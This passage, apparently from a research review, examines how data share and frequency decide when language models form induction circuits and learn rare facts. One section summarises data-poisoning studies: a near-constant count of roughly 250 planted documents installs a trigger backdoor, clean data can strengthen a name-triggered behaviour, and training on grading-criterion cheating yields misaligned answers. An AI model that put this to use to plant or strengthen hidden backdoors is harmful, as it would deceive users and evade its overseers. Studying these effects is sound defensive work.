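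OLMo's slower completion is harder to dismiss. OLMo processes about as many tokens per update as Pythia, so the formula would give a similar onset, but its first published checkpoint, at 2 billion tokens, is too late to test that. Xu describes OLMo's training data as a web corpus, whereas Pythia trained on the Pile, which is more repetitive than the web corpora in the table above. Less repetition would make the heads strengthen more slowly after the same start, as it did when Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of repetitive passages. The two models also differ in architecture, and Xu had only one run of each.

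Calling these circuits "completed" is imprecise, because the heads in them change. Xu compared the heads that passed the test for induction heads when the circuit first appeared with those that passed at the end of training. In each model, only about a third of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. In Pythia, removing three early heads that later stopped passing lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10 percentage points when the circuit formed, but had no effect at the end of training, when those heads attended mostly to the first token of the text. In OLMoE, two early heads had switched to finding earlier occurrences of the current token and no longer passed as induction heads, but removing one of them still made copying worse.

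Where the heads form also depends on chance. In *What Survives the Reset*, three runs of a model trained from scratch produced induction heads at 12 different places in the network, none of them common to all three runs.

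## Facts and other rare items in a training mixture

A model with induction heads can complete "Ada" with "Kovacs" if the full name appears earlier in the same text. If her birthplace isn't in the text, the model can supply it only from its weights, so the fact has to recur across the training data. In this section, data density can mean a dataset's share of the mixture (the mixing ratio), how often a fact appears per training token, or the total number of times it appears. In some experiments a model learns a rare item only above a certain share or frequency, while in others a fixed count is enough, however large the rest of the data.

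### How a recall circuit forms

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small transformer on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer, and templates turned these into sentences. The test used wordings the model had never seen for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence didn't help.

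The model first learned how common each attribute value was overall. Its loss then plateaued for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about any individual. It began to learn which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau.

Earlier research on trained models suggests that recalling a fact takes three steps. An early attention layer gathers the parts of a name at its last token. MLP layers then use the combined name to look up stored facts, and a late attention layer carries the relevant fact to the position where the model predicts it. Until the late layer learns to attend to the name, the error signal from predictions spreads over irrelevant tokens, and the MLP layers get little information about what to store.

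To test this, the researchers saved one model's attention patterns at many points in its training and imposed them on models trained from scratch. Patterns saved after the plateau removed it in the new models. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, probably because attention had moved to the words that reveal the type of attribute, which helps a model learn overall statistics but not facts about individuals. The experiment shows that attention causes the delay, but it doesn't isolate the components involved. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses a more direct measure for similar facts, scoring a candidate circuit by how strongly it favours the correct attribute over one taken from a corrupted version of the question.

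The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people. Each person appears less often when there are more of them, so low frequency delays the circuit's formation. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau shrank, but the model then learned the rare people more slowly. Changing the distribution during training worked better than any fixed distribution. The sparse-attention experiments described earlier had suggested such a schedule but did not include one.

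### Biographies mixed with web text

Training on biographies alone produced a delay, but adding web text produced something much closer to a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on data that included a minority of invented biographies, with five attributes per person. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored value exactly, so guessing scored about 0.4%.

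These are the results for 70 million parameters, 320,000 people and 32 billion training tokens, averaged over three random seeds.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The transition was sharper in a model with 410 million parameters trained with biographies of 1.28 million people. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. Varying the model's size at a fixed ratio gave the same kind of curve, and smaller ratios required larger models. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so the jump wasn't an artifact of exact-match scoring.

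Gu and colleagues then checked whether low ratios only delay learning. They trained the 70-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 for 512 billion tokens, during which each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. At a ratio of 0.4, about 400 appearances per biography had been enough for 40% accuracy. The larger model also stayed near zero at a ratio of 0.2 when training lasted four times as long, with about 200 appearances per biography.

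In the two-weight model without decay, halving the density doubles the wait. The wait for the biographies followed that rule only at ratios above 0.4. As the ratio fell below 0.4, the wait grew much faster, and at 0.25 it was more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios. This is the strongest evidence so far in a language model for a threshold rather than an ordinary delay.

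The evidence for the largest models is weaker. Gu and colleagues trained models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on only two and one billion tokens, with data about 20,000 and 10,000 people, respectively. Both models showed a transition as the mixing ratio changed, but the runs were too short to distinguish a threshold from a delay.

Batch size had little effect on accuracy. Trends were similar at each ratio with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, although smaller batches did slightly better at the higher ratios. Frequency per token therefore seems to matter more than frequency per update. Induction heads, by contrast, needed more tokens when batches were larger.

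The thresholds also appear when models learn procedures. Gu and colleagues added worked examples of calculating the slope of a line through two points to a mathematics dataset, then mixed that dataset with web text. Accuracy again rose sharply with both ratio and model size. At a ratio of 0.4, the model had seen less than 5% of the possible problems but solved 60% of a random test set, so it had learned a procedure. In a second task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples at a ratio of 0.5.

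### Where limited capacity goes

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by competition for a model's limited capacity. They assume that a model can hold at most M bits of information, where M is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and that long training leads to the allocation of those bits with the lowest total loss. Each bit then goes wherever it lowers the loss most.

Suppose a fact appears with frequency p within the biographies, and the biographies make up a share r of the training data. Storing one more bit of the fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, so the average saving per training token is

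rp

This saving stays the same until the model has stored all the facts. Web text offers diminishing returns. If M bits of capacity bring the loss on web text down to C + AM^(−α), where C, A and α are constants, one more bit saves

(1 − r)αAM^(−(α+1))

When the web's saving is greater even for the last available bit, the best allocation gives nothing to the biographies. The two savings are equal at the threshold. For small r, the threshold frequency of a fact in the whole mixture, f = rp, therefore follows

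f ∝ M^(−(α+1))

A larger model has already used the best opportunities in the web text, so a rarer fact becomes worth storing.

The theory predicts that capacity shifts gradually to the biographies as r rises above the threshold, but memorization can still appear to jump. At the common estimate of two bits per parameter, all the attributes of 720,000 people would fill only about 4% of the capacity of a 410-million-parameter model, so a small shift in allocation is enough to store them. The 320,000 people in the smaller experiment would fill at least a tenth of the 70-million-parameter model's capacity, so memorization would rise more gradually there.

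To test the exponent, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies, divided into 100 groups with very different frequencies, at a mixing ratio of 0.01. For each model, they went through the groups from most to least common and took the threshold to be the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80%. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, while the measured exponent was 1.152. This difference has a larger effect over a wider range of model sizes, as these figures show for a hypothetical threshold of one appearance per 100 million tokens in the smallest model.

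| Parameters | Threshold with the predicted exponent | Threshold with the measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | Once per 0.1 billion tokens | Once per 0.1 billion tokens |
| 1 billion | Once per 1.9 billion | Once per 1.4 billion |
| 10 billion | Once per 37 billion | Once per 20 billion |

In measurements, a model ten times larger needs about one fourteenth of the frequency, while the theoretical figure is one nineteenth. The agreement is good, considering that the exponent comes from a different quantity, the loss on web text. The formula doesn't give the threshold itself, so a researcher still has to measure it in at least one model.

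The quantization model, which *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews, gives the same exponent. It treats knowledge as separate units that a network learns from most to least common. If the frequency of the k-th most common unit is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), a network with room for n units has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α), and the frequency of the rarest unit it holds is proportional to n^(−(α+1)). The two derivations aren't independent, because both equate the value of the last stored item with the slope of the loss curve.

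Frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which networks learn tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) trained small networks on tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. When the power law was steep, wider networks used the extra width to learn further details of the common tasks before learning rarer ones. Gu and colleagues' theory allows for this, because in it capacity goes where each unit most reduces the loss. The results also agree with the toy model of superposition, in which wider networks stored rarer features.

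Capacity can hardly explain every transition in these experiments. A model with 6.9 billion parameters that has trained on one billion tokens is unlikely to be full, so something else probably set its threshold. (A later section covers an explanation based on rates.)

### Fewer biographies, better recall

If a fact's own frequency decides whether the model stores it, removing some of the biographies should help, because each remaining one appears more often when the mixing ratio is fixed. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million people at a mixing ratio of 0.2.

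| People kept | Share kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 100% | 0.4% |
| 800,000 | 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 720,000 | 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 640,000 | 50% | 37.5% |
| 320,000 | 25% | 23.5% |

The percentages appear to cover all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers dropped. If they covered only the people kept, recall would be worst for the smallest set, even though its biographies were repeated most. If they do cover everyone, the model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled more than 90% of the attributes in them.

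Cutting the number of people from 800,000 to 720,000 raised each biography's frequency by only 11%, but accuracy rose from almost zero to 40%. Because the share of biographies, the length of training and the model were all unchanged, this clearly shows that the frequency of each individual fact matters.

The evidence that learning the biographies reduced the capacity available for web text is less clear. In the runs that learned them, the loss on web text was about 0.02 higher than in the run with all 1.28 million people, as expected if the two compete for capacity. But the loss was just as high in the run with 800,000 people, which had learned almost nothing about them.

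Gu and colleagues found a similar effect with real biographies. They continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on a mixture with 10% Wikipedia biographies, covering about 275,000 people. Removing half of the people quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. Keeping everyone but adding short entries with just a name, a birth date and an occupation worked even better. These entries let each fact appear more often in the same number of tokens. When they totaled 30% of the original dataset's length, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

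### Facts in natural text

In ordinary training data, the frequency of a fact is uncontrolled and hard to count. Gu and colleagues used PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and estimated frequency from the monthly views of the matching Wikipedia page. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell as a power of model size, but the exponent differed between families.

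The relationship is too loose for precise predictions. Gu and colleagues fitted it to 30 models, then used it to estimate GPT-4's size from the facts the model had learned. They got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

Recall averaged over many facts shows no sharp threshold in frequency. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined six checkpoints of OLMo and found that the probability of correct recall rose linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. This relationship appeared early in training.

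Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similarly gradual curve across model sizes. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether they were real. An S-shaped function of the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation in reference quality across 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and 74% to 94% within single model families.

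The average can be smooth even if each fact has a threshold. Smith and colleagues derive their curve from such a threshold, assuming that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other stored facts. If frequencies follow a power law, there are always a few more facts just below the current threshold, so the number of known facts grows steadily as the threshold falls. Smith and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.24 for the frequencies of scholarly concepts. Together with the exponent of 1.152 that Gu and colleagues found, this implies that a model ten times larger would know about 8.5 times as many facts, with no jump in the total.

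The two studies differ greatly on how much a larger model helps. In the middle of Smith and colleagues' curve, a tenfold increase in model size typically raised quality by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a tenfold increase in publications raised it by only 0.08. At those rates, a model ten times larger would make up for a topic being several hundred times rarer, compared with a fact being 14 times rarer in the other study. However, the number of publications on a topic is a poor guide to how often any one of them appears, because a larger literature mostly adds new papers instead of repeating old ones.

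A model's size can determine whether it learns a skill that applies to many facts at all. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) studied tasks that involve comparing two entities. Models first relied on how common the entities were, then on their position in the question, and only later on a correct method. Small models did not develop the correct method when the density of task examples was below a critical level. In the OLMo-2 family, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never developed it, while the 13-billion model did so after about one trillion tokens and the 32-billion model after 400 billion.

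### Counting appearances

Other results fit a fixed count better than a frequency. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models encode relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For some relations, one linear transformation turns the model's internal vector for any subject into the vector from which it predicts the answer. To check whether a model uses this encoding, the researchers edited the subject's vector and tested whether the answer changed as intended. They called an encoding nearly perfect when more than 90% of the edits worked.

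The following thresholds are counts of how often a subject and its answer occurred together in the training data, averaged over the subject–answer pairs in a relation.

| Model | Co-occurrences above which the encoding was nearly perfect on average |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | About 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | About 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | About 4,000 |

The number of co-occurrences each OLMo model needed stayed the same throughout training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A thousand co-occurrences amount to one per 41 million tokens at the first checkpoint and one per 2 billion at the last, so the required frequency fell almost fiftyfold. The larger OLMo model needed a quarter as many co-occurrences as the smaller one, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size, as Merullo and colleagues say.

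They also note that they didn't retrain any model with different counts, so the link is a correlation. Some relations developed the encoding at lower counts, and a model can recall facts without it. After seeing five examples, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although only 44% of the edits worked and each star and its constellation had occurred together just 21 times on average.

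*Effective Frontiers* (2026) offers a simple theory of why the number of times a pattern appears in training might matter. In this theory, a model learns a pattern once it has seen it a minimum number of times, so doubling the data halves the share of the data that the pattern must make up.

The clearest test comes from research on data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in the training data to change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents.

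| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Result with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Backdoor formed |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Backdoor formed |

The models with 2 and 7 billion parameters gave the same result. A hundred documents were not enough, so the required number was between 100 and 250, while their share of the training data fell by a factor of 22. The backdoors also formed at similar stages of training in models of different sizes.

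By itself, this comparison doesn't contradict the capacity theory. If training data grow in proportion to model size and the threshold frequency falls as M^(−1.152), the number of documents at the threshold falls only as M^(−0.152). From the smallest model to the largest, that number drops by 37%, for instance from 240 to about 150. An experiment with 100, 250 and 500 documents would not detect this drop.

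Experiments with a fixed model size are harder to reconcile with a frequency threshold. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and the number of poisoned examples still determined success. The same was true when they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5%. In fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

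One explanation is that an item must appear often enough to be worth storing and enough times in total for the model to learn it. Suppose an item needs 200 appearances and a frequency of at least one per billion tokens. In a run of fewer than 200 billion tokens, any item that appears 200 times is also frequent enough, so only the count matters. In a longer run, frequency is the limit, so extra training doesn't help.

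The poisoned documents seem to have been above the density threshold, where their count matters. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each appeared about once per 115 million tokens. Scaling this with the measured exponent gives a threshold of about once per 1.4 billion tokens for a 600-million-parameter model. One of the 250 poisoned documents appeared about every 48 million tokens, almost 30 times as often. A backdoor also takes up little of the model's capacity, because one rule covers every poisoned document, whereas each biography adds new information. The comparison is rough, and no experiment described here has tested both conditions on the same item.

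The number of planted examples doesn't always determine by itself whether a model learns a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues concentrated the examples in fewer batches, the model needed more examples to learn it. They suspect that learning requires a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened the backdoor in the Pythia model. The researchers tested only a few simple backdoors and didn't examine whether these survive realistic safety training.

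The count rule applies to a specific hidden behaviour, not to general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much corrupted training data worsened a model's predictions on clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share, with no threshold. They prove that a smooth dependence near the best solution would normally make the damage proportional to the square of the share, but the measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Both the exponent and the size of the effect changed with model size and training time.

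### When clean data strengthens a rare pattern

Adding clean data lowers the share of a planted pattern in the training mixture. All the results described so far suggest that this weakens the pattern or makes no difference, but it can also strengthen it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples intended to make it answer in German whenever the prompt contained a particular name.

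| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Poisoned share | German answers to prompts with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 4.8% | 72% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 30% | 59% |
| 0 | 30,000 | 0% | 0% |

The model didn't answer in German without the name. Extra training steps don't explain the difference, because training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had no effect. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, also without clean data, produced at most 4% German answers.

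Clarke and colleagues explain this by contrast. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the data don't show which of them goes with the behaviour. In their model of learning, attributing the behaviour to the task requires a smaller change in the weights. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out that explanation and leave the name. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the strength of the learned behaviour is

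1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

where a and c measure the resistance to changing the weights for the task and for the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values chosen for illustration, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 with 100,000 clean ones. However many clean examples there are, the strength can't exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), so too few poisoned examples still have little effect.

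The experiments support this need for a minimum count. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B began to learn the behaviour from about 500 poisoned ones. The formula doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from another family, learned it from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

The effect also occurred in a small image classifier, where adding 9,000 clean images raised the rate of triggered errors from 10% to 61% on types of image that had never been poisoned. In another test, Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of cheating on a grading criterion, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When given that instruction, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to human interests, for example). The figure rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the training examples involved cheating and the rest were clean, so testing the suspect data alone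 would have missed most of the effect.

Souly and colleagues always mixed their planted documents with plenty of clean text, so their count rule may depend on the contrast with that text. Clarke and colleagues studied small models, mostly in fine-tuning, and didn't test pretraining. Dilution also had a limit in their experiments, where adding more clean data weakened the behaviour again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

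## The share of repeated text needed during continued training

Data density here means the share of each batch that consists of passages in which a string of tokens repeats. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) found that small language models formed an induction circuit only when repeated text made up more than about a quarter of their training data. Dong's explanation is that ordinary text erodes a partly formed circuit at every step, and below a certain share the repeated passages can't restore it fast enough. Competition for space in the weights should hardly hold the circuit back, because it copies from the text in front of it and doesn't store facts or triggers, which do take up space.

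### A threshold near 27%

Dong started from Pythia models without a working induction circuit and continued training them on plain text mixed with repeated passages. The circuit counted as formed when the best head's prefix-matching score passed 0.5. At 70 million parameters, none of 12 runs with shares up to 0.26 formed it, while four of five did at 0.28. Formation took about 1,400 steps at a share of 0.30 and 470 at 0.50. Dong fitted the wait as

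wait ∝ (share − threshold)^(−0.62)

which grows without limit as the share falls towards the threshold. With a threshold of 0.26 or 0.27, the formula makes the wait at 0.30 about 3 to 3.5 times the wait at 0.50, close to the observed ratio of 3.

The circuit also formed in both runs that started from random weights, about 700 steps after Dong added repeated passages. On plain text alone, the score stayed at 0.02–0.03 for 16,000 steps. In OLMo 1B, the circuit likewise formed in both runs with added repeats and in neither of the two without.

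Larger batches did not substitute for a larger share of repeated text. No run at a share of 0.20 formed the circuit at any batch size from 8 to 64, while every run at 0.35 or more did. This test is weaker than it looks, because above the threshold the wait shrank only with the 0.33 power of batch size. Making the batch eight times larger therefore helped about as much as doubling the length of the run, and the test would have missed a circuit that took several times that long to form. The diverging wait is better evidence for a real threshold, as is Dong's observation that partly formed circuits stalled and shrank when the share was below it. There were also few runs. Twelve failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 24%, and Baherwani and colleagues found that small Pythia models acquire a copying ability at very different times depending on the seed.

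The 27% figure does not apply to ordinary pretraining, where induction heads form without added repeats. Dong's runs process far fewer tokens per step than ordinary pretraining, and Dong claims only that the structure of the results, not the constants, should carry over. Some of the runs that failed on plain text might have formed induction heads with longer training. For batches of 8 sequences of 128 tokens, for example, the formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads start to form at about 13,000 updates, so a run of 16,000 would end soon afterwards. Dong's paper dates from July 2026, and no other group appears to have published a replication or critique of it yet.

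### Why the circuit can't start weak and stay weak

Suppose a circuit needs two attention patterns, each of which places a fraction a of its attention on the right token. The circuit's strength is φ = a². If neither pattern is useful alone, the training signal for each is proportional to the other, as in the two-weight model. Softmax adds another factor of a, because a position that receives almost no attention hardly affects the output, so the gradient on its score is tiny. Each pattern therefore grows at a rate proportional to a², and the circuit's strength grows at a rate proportional to

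2a × a² = 2φ^1.5

With K patterns instead of two, the exponent is 2 − 1/K.

Training on the rest of the data pushes the same heads to attend to other tokens. By the same property of softmax, the attention lost this way is proportional to the attention already on the right tokens, so φ erodes at a rate proportional to φ. When φ is close to zero, φ^1.5 is much smaller than φ, so erosion exceeds growth at any share of repeated text that leaves some competing data. Growth also stops at φ = 1, because a model that already predicts correctly gets no further training signal.

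An invented example shows what follows. Let c be the share of repeated text, and let

dφ/dt = 2φ[c√φ(1 − φ) − 0.14(1 − c)]

where the 0.14 sets the strength of the erosion and puts the threshold close to the measured one. The quantity √φ(1 − φ) never exceeds 0.385, its value at φ = 1/3. The bracket can therefore be positive only if 0.385c is greater than 0.14(1 − c), which requires a share above 0.267. Below that, the circuit shrinks whatever its strength.

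The last column of the table shows the smooth onset of the two-weight model. It replaces √φ(1 − φ) with 1 − φ and adjusts the erosion to give the same threshold.

| Share c | Strength needed before the circuit grows | Strength at which it settles | Settling strength with the smooth onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Never grows | 0 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
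| 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

In the two-weight model, growth and erosion are both proportional to φ near zero, so a share of repeated text just above the threshold supports a very weak circuit. With growth proportional to φ^1.5, no weak circuit is stable, so the strength at which the circuit settles jumps from zero to one third at the threshold. Dong's proof requires only that growth vanish faster than linearly near zero and stop when the circuit is complete.

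Without the extra factor from softmax, growth in this two-part circuit would be linear and the onset would be smooth. This fits the contrast Lavie and colleagues found between softmax and linear attention, though their control parameter was the number of training examples.

A new circuit starts near zero strength, so even above the threshold it shrinks unless random variation between batches carries it past the required strength. The calculated threshold is the share of repeated text at which a circuit that has already formed can last. Whether a circuit forms also depends on chance and the length of the run, so experiments on formation may overestimate the threshold. The exponent of 0.62 is a measured value and does not follow from this argument.

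### How well the argument fits induction

The argument assumes that no part of the circuit is useful until the others are in place. Dong built a synthetic task that guarantees this. The network must determine whether the number of ones among K particular bits is odd or even, and if even one of those bits is unknown, both answers are equally likely. Dong then trained networks that already had some of the parts. Those missing three parts took a median of 4,550 steps when the full circuit had three parts, 6,225 when it had four and 5,412 when it had five. The wait seems to depend on the number of missing parts, not on the size of the circuit, although the 95% intervals all include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

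An earlier version of the task, which asked for the sum of K tokens, turned out to have a shortcut. When K was 3 or more, the networks used a rule with only two terms, and Dong withdrew the measurements that depended on it.

Dong removed single attention heads from recently formed circuits in Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, covering seven abilities. In the 32 cases where the test could distinguish parts that contribute separately from parts that only work together, the model kept a median of 17% of its ability, compared with the 50% to 83% expected if each part made its own contribution. Removing a random other head had no effect. This is good evidence that a finished circuit needs all its parts, but it doesn't show that a half-built part receives no training signal of its own.

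The previous-token head can apparently develop without the induction head, because Dong saw it keep growing on plain text while the induction head was absent. Once it is in place, only one part may still be missing. In that case K = 1, so the exponent 2 − 1/K equals 1, growth is linear, and the onset should be smooth. The argument therefore applies to induction only if at least two other parts still have to develop together. These could be matching and copying, since Singh and colleagues found that they depend on each other.

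The mathematics is also only partly general. Attention weights in any softmax layer change in proportion to themselves, which is an exact identity. But Dong proves the other two ingredients, a lasting pull from competing data and a signal on each part proportional to the product of the others, only in a simplified model. In that model each head always attends to the same relative positions, whereas an induction head chooses positions by their content. The model also includes a gate that signals the current task to the output layer, which Dong calls the most idealised assumption. The claim that circuits form through rare random events depends on a property of the training noise that nobody has proved for transformers.

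### What counts as competition

If ordinary text erodes the circuit, the threshold should depend on what else is in the batch. Dong tested this in small synthetic networks by diluting the same target task with three kinds of material.

| Material added | Wait when the target's share halves | Threshold found |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Unchanged | No |
| One copying task | 1.2 times as long | No |
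| 24 copying tasks, more than the network has heads | 1.5 times as long, rising to 3.2 times at low shares | Yes |

Random tokens contain nothing to learn, so they don't pull the weights in any consistent direction. They shrink the gradient from the target, but the Adam optimiser rescales its steps and largely cancels this. The network learned the single copying task within about 100 steps, after which that task produced little error. Learning it also helped the target circuit form, because it left behind an attention head that the circuit could use. At intermediate dilution, the circuit formed faster than with no dilution. With 24 tasks, the network always had something left to learn.

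The networks used weight decay throughout, so decay alone did not produce the threshold. Dong concludes that the relevant density is the target's share of the gradient, measured against competing data that the network can always learn more from. Natural text is presumably such data, so the same 20% share of repeated passages could be enough in one mixture and too little in another. Dong did not repeat the dilution test on Pythia, where replacing the plain text with random tokens should remove the threshold if the explanation is right.

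### Keeping a formed circuit

The calculation also implies that a formed circuit should dissolve if the share of repeated text falls too low. Dong let circuits form in the synthetic network at a share of 0.25, then lowered the share and trained for another 30,000 steps.

| Share after the change | Circuits that survived, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (no change) | 8 |
| 0.06 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 8 |
| 0.005 | 5 |
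| 0.001 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 |

With no target examples, the circuits fell to chance performance within 200 steps. That result alone provides little evidence about a threshold, since nothing was left to maintain the circuits. The comparison between shares of 0.02 and 0.001 is more informative, because training included target examples in both cases and survival still fell from eight to two (p = 0.007).

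Formation became erratic in the same range. At a share of 0.5%, some runs formed the circuit after 3,800 to 6,900 steps and others only after 83,000 to 159,000. One run formed the circuit and then lost it, and another still had none after 200,000 steps. Both tests place the threshold between 0.1% and 0.5%, but the outcome changes gradually across that range. Dong predicts that circuits would appear briefly and vanish in much longer Pythia runs below 27%, but nobody has tested this.

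The synthetic threshold is also at least 50 times lower than Pythia's. The minimum share depends on the circuit, the network and the competing data, so a value measured in one system can't be used in another.

### Three model sizes

Among the Pythia models, the threshold fell from about 0.27 at 70 million parameters to 0.20 at 160 million and 0.17 at 410 million. Dong fitted a power law,

threshold = 0.26 × (parameters/70 million)^(−0.26)

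but other curves fit the same three points. One of them is 0.149 + 0.121 × (70 million/parameters), which levels off instead of falling towards zero.

| Parameters | Measured | Power law | Curve that levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| 160 million | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 410 million | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 7 billion | – | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 70 billion | – | 0.04 | 0.15 |

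The curves agree to within 0.01 where there are measurements but differ by a factor of two at 7 billion parameters, so Dong presents the power law as a hypothesis. The direction of the trend is more believable than its form, although many of the experiments had only two or three runs per setting. The trend doesn't contradict Aoyama and colleagues' finding that model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads emerge, because they measured timing on text that was already repetitive enough.

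### Learning rates or limited capacity

Gu and colleagues proposed a capacity theory for biographies, which describes how a model best uses its storage after long training, while Dong's theory describes whether a circuit grows or shrinks at each step. Both predict that longer training below the threshold doesn't help and that the threshold falls as models grow. Both also depend on a share of the data, not a total amount. Dong presents the failure of larger batches as evidence against a capacity explanation, but either theory would predict it.

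The size of the benefit from copying is a better reason to doubt that capacity explains the induction threshold. Suppose a fifth of all tokens lie in repeated passages, the model could copy half of those, and copying lowers the loss on each by 3. The average loss would fall by 0.3. By comparison, Gu and colleagues considered the damage to a model's general abilities unacceptable in a run where the loss on web text had risen by 0.05. A model that used its capacity well would surely use a few attention heads for copying if this lowered the loss by 0.3, so when a model doesn't form them, it suggests that training can't easily reach the better solution.

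The evidence is less clear for facts. Capacity predicted the effect of model size well, but it can hardly explain the transitions in the largest models, which had probably trained too briefly to reach capacity. Competition between learning rates could explain them, but Dong did not test this explanation on facts. Model size also has a larger effect on facts. A model ten times larger needs a fact to appear only about one fourteenth as often, while under Dong's power law the same increase in size lowers the share of repeated text needed by only 45%.

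### When the repeated text comes too late

The growth of a circuit can depend on the order of the training data, even though the best use of a model's capacity does not. Dong trained 70-million-parameter models on plain text for different lengths of time before adding repeated passages. Without initial plain text, the induction circuit took 506 steps to form. After 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, it took about 1,110. After 3,600 steps, it did not form within the next 4,400. The cutoff after which the circuit no longer formed was near 3,200 steps for this model size, above 6,000 for the 160-million-parameter model, and above 8,000 for the 410-million-parameter model.

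Validation loss fell steadily from 5.46 to 1.63, with no sign of a problem. The final value is very low for such a small model, so the plain text was probably narrow or repetitive, which may have made the deadline earlier.

Dong attributes the failure to attention heads becoming fixed in other patterns. During the wait, attention became more concentrated, and the increase correlated strongly with the added delay (r = 0.93). Resetting only the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, allowed the circuit to form in all six models, which supports this explanation. Resetting the value and output weights, which determine what heads pass on, allowed it to form in none of the six, the same result as no reset. More repeated text could also make the circuit form, but only at a share above about 0.71. The threshold density therefore depends on what the model has already learned.

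Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, studied a broader loss of learning ability in models with 5 to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, five billion tokens at a time, and regularly tested how efficiently a copy learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at learning it. The decline began later in larger models, roughly in proportion to model size to the power 0.83. Three smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together showed the same decline, so sudden changes of language weren't the cause.

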